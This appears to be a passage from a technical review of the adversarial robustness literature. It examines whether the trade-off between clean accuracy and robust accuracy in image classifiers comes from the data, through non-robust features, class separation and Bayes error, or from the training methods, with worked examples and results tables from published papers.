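More classes could widen the gap in clean accuracy because an attacker has more wrong answers to aim for, some very similar to the right one, such as maple for oak. Fewer examples per class could also widen it because more subpopulations appear only once or twice. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and a gap of 8.5 points, so the number of classes cannot be the only influence. But it also has over 1,200 images per class, larger images and half the perturbation budget. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 differ in both the number of classes and the number of images per class, so comparing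 them cannot separate the two explanations. Training on ten CIFAR-10 classes with only 500 images each would reduce the number of images per class while keeping the number of classes the same.

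## Do accurate classifiers rely on patterns that an attacker can reverse?

Part of a classifier's clean accuracy may come from non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label but can be reversed by an attacker within the perturbation budget. Adversarial training discourages a network from using these features, which lowers clean accuracy if they are useful. On this view, the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from the data, so neither more examples nor a better training method would remove it.

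### One strong feature and thousands of weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a distribution for which this is provably true. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input consists of d + 1 numbers:

- x₁ equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise.
- Each of the other d numbers follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, independently of the rest.

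When p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a classifier that uses only x₁ is right 95% of the time. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01. Its sign is wrong only when the average misses its mean by at least three standard deviations, so it matches the label 99.9% of the time.

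If an attacker can change every number by up to 0.06, they can shift each weak feature by that amount against the label. This moves each weak feature's mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, and the average then gives the wrong answer 99.9% of the time. The shift is only 6% of a weak feature's standard deviation, and it is too small to change the sign of x₁, which is always 1 or −1.

The theorem covers every possible classifier. If the budget is at least 2η and clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then

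robust accuracy ≤ δ × p / (1 − p)

When the attacker reverses the weak features of an input from class +1, the result has x₁ = +1 and weak features typical of class −1 in 95% of cases. Unmodified inputs from class −1 look the same in the 5% of cases where x₁ = +1. A classifier that labels such inputs +1 is correct on the attacked ones and wrong on the unmodified ones. Such inputs are 19 times as common among attacked inputs from class +1 as among unmodified inputs from class −1 (0.95/0.05), so each percentage point of clean error allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy.

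A clean accuracy of 99% (δ = 0.01) therefore limits robust accuracy to 19%, and a clean accuracy of 96% limits it to 76%. At 95% clean accuracy, the limit is also 95%, and the rule that uses only x₁ reaches it. Unlimited data would not help, because the Bayes classifier relies on the weak features.

Tsipras and colleagues also prove that the training method determines which kind of classifier results. When η is at least 4/√d, standard training of a common type of linear classifier gives a clean accuracy above 99% and a robust accuracy below 1%, while adversarial training gives an accuracy of p on both measures.

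Robustness lowers clean accuracy by only about 5 points in this example, because the weak features add only that much to the accuracy of x₁ alone. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for its own models, where the trade-off comes entirely from non-robust features and is small when they contribute little to clean accuracy.

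Linear classifiers for handwritten digits behave in much the same way. Tsipras and colleagues found that standard training gave weight even to features weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to features below a certain correlation. Standard training on only the strongly correlated features also produced a robust classifier. Adding weakly correlated features raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy.

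### Robust and non-robust training sets

Nobody can list the features that a deep network uses in photographs. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, therefore used trained networks to separate them. They define a feature f as any function that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if

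E[ y × f(x) ] > 0

and robustly useful if this stays positive after the worst allowed change to x. In the example above, x₁ scores 0.90 before an attack of size 0.06 and 0.84 after it. A weak feature scores 0.03 before the attack and −0.03 after it, so it is useful but not robust.

To build a training set with mostly robust features, they proceeded as follows:

1. Train a network adversarially on CIFAR-10.
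2. For each training image, pick another training image at random as a starting point.
3. Change the starting image by gradient descent until it produces nearly the same values in the network's last internal layer as the original image.
4. Give the result the original image's label.

The features that the robust network uses should then match the label, while anything left over from the starting image is unrelated to the label. The control is a non-robust set built in the same way from a network with standard training. The table gives results on ordinary test images, with attack budgets measured in Euclidean distance.

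| Training set and method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, standard training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Robust set, standard training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Non-robust set, standard training | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Standard training produced a partly robust network when only the training images were changed, so the data affect robustness. But this network was much less robust than the adversarially trained one, and later tests found a larger gap. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports a robust accuracy of 18.9% under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.5. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeats the experiment with maximum-norm budgets. At 8/255, the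 network trained on the robust set had a robust accuracy of 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network.

Li and colleagues conclude that vulnerability does not come from the data alone. Crawford and colleagues think instead that the robust set still contains non-robust features. They used the network trained on the robust set to build another training set, and the new images looked much more like those in the non-robust set. If Crawford and colleagues are right, the failure is weak evidence about whether features cause the vulnerability, but it means that nobody has cleanly separated the two kinds of feature in photographs.

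### Learning from images that seem mislabelled

A second experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is better evidence that non-robust features are useful. For each training image, they chose a target class at random and changed the image slightly, within a Euclidean distance of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, so that a standard network predicted that class. They then labelled the image with the target class. Nearly all the labels seem wrong to a person, since a picture labelled "cat" might still look like a dog. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unmodified images with the correct labels.

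| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet (nine groups of animals) |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed images, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed images, each class always mapped to the next | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on the nine groups if they were equally common. The small change was the only deliberate link between the images and their new labels. If such changes relied on meaningless quirks of the first network, the second network could not have learned from them to classify ordinary photographs, so the changes must have contained patterns that also occur in real members of the target class.

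A small amount of visible, robust evidence for the target class might have leaked into the changed images, and a 2019 follow-up analysis by Gabriel Goh found that such leakage could account for some of the accuracy with random targets. The fixed mapping avoids this problem. If every dog is labelled as the next class, a network that learned the visible pattern would misclassify ordinary dogs and score worse than guessing, but the trained network scored 43.7%. Crawford and colleagues replicated the effect, obtaining 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with the fixed mapping. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) makes the same claim for biomedical images.

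Shared features would also explain why, as Szegedy's group had observed, adversarial examples often fool networks trained on separate data. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the images with the fixed mapping. The designs that learned more from these images were easier to fool with attacks made for the original network.

### Detail that people barely see

These features may be fine image detail. *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) used a Fourier transform to split images into low frequencies, which hold the broad shapes, and high frequencies, which hold rapid changes between neighbouring pixels. The paper shows eight CIFAR-10 test images that a network classified correctly from the high frequencies alone. The network misclassified the low-frequency versions, although these looked almost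 the same as the originals to a person.

If the network classifies such an image correctly, it must misclassify the low-frequency version, so an attacker whose budget covers removing the high frequencies can always cause an error. This proves a conflict for individual images, but the eight examples don't show how common the conflict is, because Wang and colleagues selected them.

Their other results suggest that high frequencies contribute little on their own. Networks trained only on low-frequency images labelled 62% to 77% of ordinary test images correctly, depending on where the researchers divided the spectrum. Networks trained only on high-frequency images fitted at least 94% of their training set but labelled only 9% to 20% of the test images correctly, which is close to guessing. The test is somewhat unfair to the high-frequency networks because ordinary images look very different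 from the ones they were trained on. Even so, the networks trained on seemingly mislabelled images did much better, so non-robust features are probably not just high-frequency detail.

Adversarial training made a network less sensitive than a standard one to the highest frequencies, but more sensitive when the high-frequency part included everything except the broadest shapes.

### Trade-offs for Gaussian data

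Accuracy and robustness can also conflict in ordinary Gaussian data, without thousands of weak features. In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020), Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues derived the best robust classifiers for two and three Gaussian classes and found that the trade-off grows when some classes are more common than others.

A one-dimensional example shows how this happens. Suppose 90% of inputs come from a class with mean −2 and 10% from a class with mean +2, both with standard deviation 1. The threshold with the lowest clean error is 0.55, which slightly favours the common class. An attacker who can move inputs by 1 effectively brings the means to −1 and +1. The classes then overlap more, so the threshold with the lowest robust error is higher, at 1.10. Moving the threshold from 0.55 to 1.10 lowers the robust error from 8.7% to 7.0% but raises the clean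 error from 1.2% to 1.9%, and clean accuracy on the rare class falls from 93% to 82%. If the classes were equally common, a threshold of 0 would minimise both clean and robust error.

*Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (2020) studies models that predict a number instead of a class. Suppose the inputs are independent standard Gaussians, and the correct output is their weighted sum plus noise with variance 0.25, where the weight vector has length 1. The true weights have a mean squared error of 0.25 on clean inputs. An attacker who can move the input a Euclidean distance of 0.5 can increase the size of each error by 0.5 times the length of the weight vector, which raises the mean squared error to 0.90. Shrinking all the weights by 27% reduces this to 0.79 but raises the clean error to 0.32. All directions are equally fragile here, so a trade-off can occur without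 a separate group of non-robust features. In classification, shrinking all the weights of a linear rule by the same factor does not move the boundary if the threshold is zero, so this particular trade-off disappears.

Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, extended the theory to a simplified version of the transformer, the network design behind most language models. The network receives labelled examples of a new task together with the input it must classify, and its parameters stay fixed. In each task the two classes have means μ and −μ and the same covariance, and a random rotation changes their orientation from task to task. If the class means in direction i are μᵢ and −μᵢ and the variance is λᵢ, the best robust classifier gives that direction the weight

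wᵢ = μᵢ / (λᵢ + τ)

where τ is zero without an attacker and grows with the budget. Without an attacker, a direction with very little variance gets a large weight even if the classes are close together in it. Such directions are useful but fragile, and increasing τ removes most of their weight.

If every direction that separates the classes has the same variance, τ shrinks all the weights equally, so the boundary doesn't move and the same classifier is best for both clean and robust accuracy. Otherwise the two goals require different boundaries. Kumano proves that the loss of clean accuracy then persists with unlimited training tasks and examples, so a shortage of data cannot be the cause in this model.

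The size of the loss depends on what the attacker can reverse. Suppose the class means are 1 and −1 in one direction, with standard deviation 1, and 0.1 and −0.1 in another, with standard deviation 0.05. The formula gives these results for Euclidean budgets:

| Budget | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Best for clean accuracy | 98.7% | 91.0% |
| 0.05 | Best for robust accuracy | 98.3% | 92.1% |
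| 0.2 | Best for clean accuracy | 98.7% | 9.0% |
| 0.2 | Best for robust accuracy | 85.5% | 79.6% |

An attacker with a budget of 0.05 can weaken the second direction but not reverse it, and robustness lowers clean accuracy by only 0.4 points. The drop grows to about 13 points at a budget of 0.2, which is enough for the attacker to reverse that direction.

This dependence also gives reason to doubt that the constructions resemble photographs. In the 2018 example, the attacker gives the weak features exactly their distribution in the other class, which erases the only nearly perfect evidence about the label. An attack on a photograph is supposed to leave what it shows unchanged, and people can still recognise the object. Kumano partly meets this objection by keeping the budget smaller than the length of μ, so the attacker can never cancel the whole signal. The conflict remains, but in the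 example it is large only when the attacker can reverse one useful part of the signal. The theorems do not establish that photographs have such parts, and the evidence that they do comes from the networks that learned from seemingly mislabelled images.

Kumano also tested transformers with ordinary attention on photographs, using pairs of classes that were absent from the original training. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4%, and clean accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%, a drop no larger than the variation between training runs.

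### Attacks that use no features

Not every adversarial example depends on a useful pattern. In 2019 Preetum Nakkiran built attacks that fooled one network but not others with the same design and training. Crawford and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment with such attacks, and the new networks scored only 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with the fixed mapping. These attacks seem to exploit accidental weak spots in one network, which Crawford and colleagues call adversarial bugs.

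To find out how common bugs are, they attacked one network and checked how much the changes also affected four others, trained the same way from different random starting points. A score of 0 means the attack did not alter the other networks' outputs, and a score of 1 means it altered them about as much as replacing the image with one from the other class. The table covers successful attacks on a standard CIFAR-10 network.

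| Maximum-norm budget | Robust accuracy | Successful attacks with a score below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Bugs are common among the weakest attacks, but at the usual budget of 8/255 nearly all successful attacks change features that the other networks also use. All five networks had the same architecture, so the score could reflect a weakness of that architecture rather than a pattern in the data. The failed relabelling experiment makes this less likely, because a new network learned almost nothing from attacks that did not carry over to other networks.

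Bugs and features also respond differently to training. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for parameters that can change slightly while the loss stays low. It raised robust accuracy at 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1% and reduced the share of low-scoring attacks from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average change needed to alter the network's features stayed at about 3/255, whereas adversarial training raised it to about 13/255. An earlier study cited by Crawford and colleagues found that sharpness-aware minimisation makes networks slightly more robust without lowering clean accuracy. It therefore appears that networks can lose some bugs without losing clean accuracy, and that clean accuracy falls when the features change, as the feature account predicts.

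*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes superposition as a different main cause of adversarial examples. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has internal dimensions, so the features overlap and a change to one disturbs others. The paper supports this with evidence from small artificial models and a standard image network. On this account, the way a network stores features can make it fragile even if the features are robust.

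### Are non-robust features useful for other tasks?

Li and colleagues doubt that non-robust features should count as useful, because a meaningless mark added to every image of one class would also predict the label. They trained networks on the robust and non-robust sets without labels, by matching altered copies of an image, filling in hidden patches or removing added noise. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's internal features and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained with ordinary images.

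For CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across these three methods and ordinary supervised training was 0.79 with the robust set but only 0.31 with the non-robust set. For Tiny ImageNet, the lowest ratios were 0.67 and 0.13, respectively. Adversarial examples also transferred well between architectures trained with labels, but poorly between training methods.

These results show that non-robust features are much less general than the patterns people see, but a classifier trained with labels may still gain from them. Most of the visible content of an image in the non-robust set comes from a randomly chosen starting image, so it is unrelated to the label. A method that trains without labels is unlikely to learn a faint pattern when it can learn this content instead. The trade-off concerns networks trained to predict labels, and their 63.3% accuracy after training on seemingly mislabelled images still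 needs an explanation.

That figure may also overstate how reliable the features are. *Natural Jammers* (2026) raises the question of whether these features sometimes mislead standard networks on unmodified photographs. If they often do, avoiding them could correct some errors but cause others.

### Why people seem to escape the trade-off

People recognise objects accurately and hardly notice the changes that fool networks. If people can recognise objects this accurately using robust features alone, those features must contain enough information for the task, and a network should be able to rely on them without losing accuracy.

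Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because networks use fragile patterns that people ignore. This may explain the last few percentage points of accuracy, but it less easily explains why adversarially trained networks make mistakes that a careful person would not. Tsipras and colleagues add that even if a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, current networks might still rely on non-robust features and lose accuracy without them. That is plausible, but it attributes part of the problem to the networks' failure to learn enough robust features rather than to the data.

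Ilyas and colleagues themselves describe a distribution in which non-robust features exist but accuracy and robustness do not conflict. Many boundaries separate its classes perfectly. Standard training finds a fragile one, while adversarial training finds one that is perfectly robust. Non-robust features can therefore explain why standard training produces fragile networks, but their existence alone does not explain why robust networks are less accurate. They force a loss of accuracy only if the robust features are not enough to classify accurately. For photographs, that depends partly on whether the perturbation budget is large enough to turn an image of one class into an image of another.

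## Does a classifier that is both accurate and robust exist for real images?

If the classes lie far enough apart that no change within the perturbation budget can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, some classifier can label both correctly, even under attack. Robust networks would then lose accuracy because of how researchers train them, not because of the images.

### Clean error plus boundary error

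Zhang and colleagues write robust error as the sum of clean error and boundary error. This equation holds for every classifier and distribution, so it does not by itself show that accuracy and robustness conflict. They conflict only if lowering one term raises the other. That happens in Zhang's example of alternating strips because strips with different labels touch. If empty gaps wider than 2ε separated the strips, a boundary down the middle of each gap would make both terms zero.

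The same group built a training method on the sum, called TRADES. Counting mistakes gives no useful gradient, so TRADES replaces each count with a loss φ that falls as its argument rises. With labels Y of +1 and −1 and a network output f(X) whose sign gives the predicted class, it minimises

E[ φ( f(X) × Y ) + max over X′ within ε of X of φ( f(X) × f(X′) / λ ) ]

The first term is small when the network agrees with the true label. The second term compares the network's outputs on the attacked and original inputs. For example, if φ(a) = max(1 − a, 0), λ = 1 and the network outputs 2 on an input from class +1, the first term is zero. If the attacker can lower the output only to 1, the product of the two outputs is 2 and the second term is also zero. If the attacker can lower it to −1, the second term is 3.

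The number λ sets the balance between accuracy and robustness. In the strip example, a very large λ leads to the Bayes classifier and a very small one to the constant rule. Ordinary adversarial training has no λ to adjust, because its loss has a single term, which compares the prediction on the attacked input with the true label.

Zhang and colleagues proved that a transformed version of this loss limits how far the robust error can exceed the lowest possible clean error. They also proved that no tighter limit of this form holds for all distributions, but that proof uses specially constructed distributions, which need not resemble photographs. In their tests, TRADES reached a robust accuracy of about 57%, while earlier defences reached at most about 47% in the same setting. Researchers have to choose λ carefully, which shows that the networks they train face a trade-off. But a network that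 brought both terms close to zero would be near the best for every value of λ.

### Distances between classes

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far apart the classes are. They call a distribution r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. For each training and test image, they searched for the closest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distances they found in the maximum norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers. The last column is a control in which they replaced all the labels with random ones.

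| Data | Usual budget | Twice the budget | Training to training | Test to training | Training to training, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.125 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.000 |

With the true labels, every distance exceeds twice the budget. Yang and colleagues then proved that any r-separated distribution has a classifier that is perfectly accurate and also perfectly robust to changes smaller than r:

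1. For each class, measure the distance from the input to the nearest possible member of that class.
2. Predict the class with the smallest distance.
3. A genuine member of a class is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other.
4. An attacker who moves it by less than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so the prediction stays the same.

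Moving the input by some amount changes each of these distances by at most that amount. Yang and colleagues call a function locally Lipschitz if its rate of change is limited in this way near the data, and they regard this smoothness as the property that robust training should aim for.

In CIFAR-10, the closest training images with different labels differ by 54 of the 255 brightness steps in at least one colour value. If all possible images with different labels were at least this far apart, the rule would withstand any change of less than 27 steps per colour value, more than three times the usual limit of 8. The theorem does not apply to constructions with overlapping classes, such as the one by Tsipras and colleagues.

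### From a sample to all possible images

The proof needs the distance to every possible member of a class, but the measurements cover only the images in a data set. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that any close pairs from different classes must be rare enough not to show up in the test sets, so high accuracy and robustness on those test sets should still be possible.

Their own control suggests that the measurement was very likely to show separation even if the classes overlapped. Random labels make the classes overlap completely, yet the smallest distances between differently labelled images in CIFAR-10 and MNIST are still above twice the budget, so the sample passes the test for separation. The images are so sparse that hardly any two, from the same class or not, lie within 16 brightness steps of each other. The average distance to the closest CIFAR-10 training image with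 a different label is 0.479 with the true labels and 0.476 with random ones. The larger minimum with true labels does indicate that very similar images tend to share a class, but the measurement cannot detect an overlap between classes that affects a few per cent of images.

Two data sets passed only after Yang and colleagues removed some images. In SVHN, one image appeared twice, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5, and another pair of very similar images included an obvious labelling mistake. Removing three of the 73,257 training images raised the smallest distance to 0.094. Restricted ImageNet contained three duplicated images, each labelled once as a cat and once as a dog, and two very noisy images. Removing plain mistakes is reasonable because they don't move the Bayes boundary, and so few images hardly affect accuracy. But most images have only one label, so repeated images are almost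 the only place where this kind of measurement could detect a truly ambiguous image.

Restricted ImageNet has only nine broad classes, so its distances are also weak evidence about the full ImageNet, whose classes include closely related dog breeds.

To show that real networks can represent such a classifier, Yang and colleagues trained networks with access to the test images. On CIFAR-10, this gave 100% clean accuracy and 99.99% robust accuracy on those images. The network design can therefore fit these particular images robustly. This does not prove that the same network could classify new images, because networks can also fit random labels.

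### What goes wrong in training

In the same experiments on CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network labelled 99.8% of unmodified training images correctly but only 83.5% of test images, compared with 93.8% of test images for a network with standard training. Under a ten-step attack, its accuracy was about 93% on the training images and 43.5% on the test images. The network had learned a rule that was both accurate and robust on the training images but generalised poorly to the test images. Yang and colleagues therefore attribute the trade-off between accuracy and robustness to training methods that either fail to make the network smooth or fail to generalise.

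Dropout was tried as a remedy for poor generalisation. On SVHN, it raised the clean accuracy of one robust method from 92.4% to 95.2%, close to the 96.7% of a standard network with dropout, and it also raised robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the most accurate robust network with dropout reached only 86.4% clean accuracy, over seven points below the standard network. Each figure comes from a single training run. The results show that better generalisation can recover part of the lost accuracy, but poor generalisation would also be expected if the robust rule for new images were less accurate.

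### Images with a known Bayes classifier

Nobody knows the Bayes classifier for photographs, so Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, made images for which they could calculate it. They took real pictures from two classes, such as smiling and unsmiling faces, fitted a separate probability model to each class, and drew new images from the two models. Each model is a mixture of many Gaussians, and each Gaussian varies mostly in a few directions. The Bayes classifier labels an image by comparing the image's density under the two models, and it was close to 100% accurate. They made twelve data sets of faces and three of handwritten digits.

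Their theorems show that the Bayes classifier's robustness depends on the symmetry of the classes. If both classes consist of flat Gaussians with the same spread and very little noise, nearly every point lies at least half the distance between the classes from the Bayes boundary, regardless of the number of dimensions. But if one class barely varies in a direction in which the other varies freely, nearly every member of the narrow class lies very close to the boundary.

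A one-dimensional example shows how this happens. Suppose two equally common classes both have mean 0, but one has standard deviation 0.01 and the other has standard deviation 1. The Bayes classifier assigns inputs between −0.030 and 0.030 to the narrow class, and its clean error is 1.3%. An attacker who can shift each input by up to 0.05 can push every member of the narrow class out of that interval, so the robust error is 53%. Widening the interval to ±0.08 lowers the robust error to 5.3% and raises the clean error to 3.2%. So even when the Bayes classifier is very fragile, a small change to it can produce a classifier that is robust and still fairly accurate.

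Richardson and Weiss made the face data asymmetric by adding one diffuse group of outliers to each class. In classifying faces as male or female, the average Euclidean change needed to fool the Bayes classifier fell from 3.3 to 0.9. Changes below about 1.5 were almost invisible in these images, while changes of about 3 visibly altered the face.

They then trained convolutional networks, the standard design for images at the time, on the symmetric data sets. All 15 networks were accurate but fragile, although the Bayes classifier was robust. For smiling faces, the average change needed was 3.14 for the Bayes classifier and 0.86 for the network. Using wider or deeper networks, or training on up to a million images, did not improve robustness. A support vector machine with a radial basis function kernel, which classifies an input by its similarity to selected training examples, needed an average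 change of 2.23 after training on the same images.

TRADES made the networks robust at only one of the settings tried, and at that setting their accuracy fell well below that of the Bayes classifier and the support vector machine. Accuracy and robustness do not conflict in these data sets, so the training method or the network must have caused the loss. This shows that a measured trade-off need not come from the data.

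This result does not establish whether an accurate and robust classifier exists for photographs, because Richardson and Weiss imposed the symmetry themselves and the generated images are somewhat blurred. On real pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, the support vector machines were again harder to fool than the networks, but 7% less accurate on average. Richardson and Weiss did little to tune them, and they note that real data may contain the asymmetries that produce a genuine trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

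A theorem in *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues, 2023) helps explain how training can miss a robust solution that exists. The paper constructs distributions with separated classes for which two networks of the same design both classify all the training and test data perfectly. One is robust, while tiny changes to the input alter the other's answer on nearly half the data. Both have zero loss on unmodified examples, and their parameters can be almost identical, so a penalty on large parameters can't reliably distinguish between them. The construction places much of the data exactly on the fragile network's decision boundary, so even random changes nearly always succeed. Real networks tolerate considerable random noise, so the theorem shows that this kind of failure is possible but doesn't describe what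 happens in them.

### A cap from overlapping classes

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, reach the opposite conclusion from Yang's group. They argue that photographs lose information, so that a blurry picture which looks like a cat may show the back of a dog. When several people relabelled CIFAR-10 images, they did not all agree on more than a third of them. From such overlap Zhang and Sun estimate the lowest possible robust error for any classifier:

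1. Estimate the density of each class by replacing every training image with a small cloud of probability.
2. Blur each density over the perturbation budget, because a robust classifier must extend each label to the surrounding points.
3. Count as errors all the blurred probability near the boundary between the blurred classes, plus whatever overlap remains elsewhere.

The resulting minimum error is 25.0% for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, at a budget of 0.1. For CIFAR-10 it is between 32.5% and 32.7%, depending on which of their figures is used, at a budget of only 2/255, a quarter of the usual one. Their estimates of the ordinary Bayes error for the two datasets are between 3.1% and 5.2%. The best certified CIFAR-10 accuracy they cite, 62.84% from 2023, is below the implied maximum of 67.49%.

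Tests of trained networks suggest that the 67.5% cap on robust accuracy at 2/255 is too low. The best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 73.7% under AutoAttack at 8/255, so it misclassified only 26.3% of images. If the cap were correct, an attacker limited to 2/255 could make it misclassify at least 32.5%, and an attacker with four times that budget could do at least as well. AutoAttack must then have missed successful attacks on at least 6% of the images, which seems unlikely for an ordinary adversarially trained network. The estimates of the Bayes error also look too high for CIFAR-10, where the best standard model labels about 99.5% of test images correctly.

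The formula itself can overstate the minimum error because it counts probability in the blurred distribution, not the original one. Suppose class A is uniform between −1.11 and −0.11, class B is uniform between 0.11 and 1.11, and the attacker's budget is 0.1. A threshold at 0 makes no mistakes, even under attack. After blurring, the classes reach to within 0.01 of the threshold, and the formula gives a minimum error of 1.6%. In CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class and 3,072 dimensions, the size of the clouds in the first step also affects how much the estimated classes overlap.

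Overlap between classes limits robust accuracy in principle, because the robust error can never be lower than the unavoidable clean error, but the size of that limit for photographs is unknown. The 2024 estimate is too doubtful to rule out a classifier that is both accurate and robust, and the distances between sampled images are too weak as evidence to show that one exists.

### Changes that alter the true class

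Part of the disagreement concerns the definition of robustness. The usual definition requires a classifier to give every point within the perturbation budget the same label as the original input. In Zhang's strip example, an attacker who moves an input into the next strip changes its true class. The Bayes classifier correctly changes its label, but this counts as a mistake under the usual definition.

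Tianyu Pang and colleagues proposed in 2022 that the target should change along with the input. The usual definition of robust error compares the classifier's output at the altered point x′ with the true class probabilities at the original point x, while theirs uses the true probabilities at x′. Under their definition, a classifier that outputs the true probabilities everywhere has zero robust error however large the allowed change, so accuracy and robustness cannot conflict in principle. In practice, nobody knows the true probabilities at altered images, so training has to use the original image's label as a substitute. For small changes to clear photographs, the two targets should be nearly the same, so the new definition cannot account for much of the accuracy lost there.

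In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues drew attention to the opposite mistake, in which a change alters the true class but the classifier keeps its old answer. The usual measure of robust accuracy counts this as a success. The constant rule in the strip example makes this mistake whenever an attacker moves an input into a strip of the other class. A large enough budget makes the problem unavoidable. With pixel values from 0 to 1, for example, a budget of 0.5 in the maximum norm lets the attacker turn every image the same grey. Training for robustness at budgets that can change the class makes a network insensitive to differences that distinguish the classes, and the choice of budget causes the resulting loss of accuracy.

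Zhang and Sun's results show that the definition of robustness can matter a great deal. For their main figures, a classifier must give the original image's correct label throughout the budget. In a stricter version, it must also correctly label any neighbouring examples, even those from another class. Under the stricter version, certified accuracy fell from 60.1% to 54.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.8% to 41.7% on Fashion-MNIST. For two overlapping crescents of points in a plane, it fell from 84.2% to practically zero, because almost every point had neighbours from the other class.

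The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) counts a change as adversarial only if it leaves the true class the same. Under this definition, a Bayes classifier has no adversarial examples if the data distribution covers every possible input. If some inputs never occur naturally, a Bayes classifier can label them wrongly without losing accuracy, and an attacker can exploit those errors. A photograph with a carefully calculated pattern added is probably such an input. If so, even a network with perfect accuracy on unaltered photographs could be wrong on many attacked ones, and correcting those errors need not reduce its accuracy.

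### How far robustness moves the boundary

Where classes do overlap, the best robust boundary generally differs from the Bayes boundary, though the two lie close together in many of the examples Frank worked out. She also found that several classifiers can share the lowest robust error but have different clean errors, so choosing the one with the lowest clean error could reduce the loss of accuracy.

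Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, proved a limit on the distance between the two rules when there are two classes and training may choose any classifier. This distance is the farthest that a point in one rule's region for a class can be from the other rule's region for the same class, within a bounded part of the input space. It is at most a constant times ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε if the boundary has corners. Both bounds require the difference between the class densities to grow at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes boundary.

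A rough calculation in two dimensions gives the same rates. The boundary error is roughly ε times the length of the boundary, weighted by how common the nearby inputs are, so adversarial training favours shorter boundaries. Shifting a curved boundary inwards by a distance t shortens it in proportion to t, which reduces the boundary error in proportion to εt. The shift also mislabels a strip of width t in which the class densities differ by up to about t, so the clean error rises in proportion to t². The two changes balance when t is proportional to ε. Cutting off a corner to a depth t also reduces the boundary error by about εt, but it affects an area of only about t², so the clean error rises by about t³ and the changes balance when t is proportional to √ε.

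The earlier example with two Gaussian classes at −2 and +2, one nine times as common as the other, behaves like the smooth case even though it has only one dimension. A budget of 0.1 moves the best threshold by 0.03, a budget of 0.2 by 0.06 and a budget of 0.5 by 0.18.

Earlier work by two of the same mathematicians gave a limit proportional to ε^(1/(d+2)), where ε is the perturbation budget and d is the number of dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 image and a budget of 8/255, this expression equals 0.999, so the old limit was useless. In the new limit, the exponent of ε does not depend on d, but the constant does. In the smooth case the constant is proportional to d, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10, and nobody has calculated the remaining factor for photographs. In the version of the theorem for finite training sets, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with d. With only ten dimensions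 and a budget of 0.1, it could require about 10²⁰ examples.

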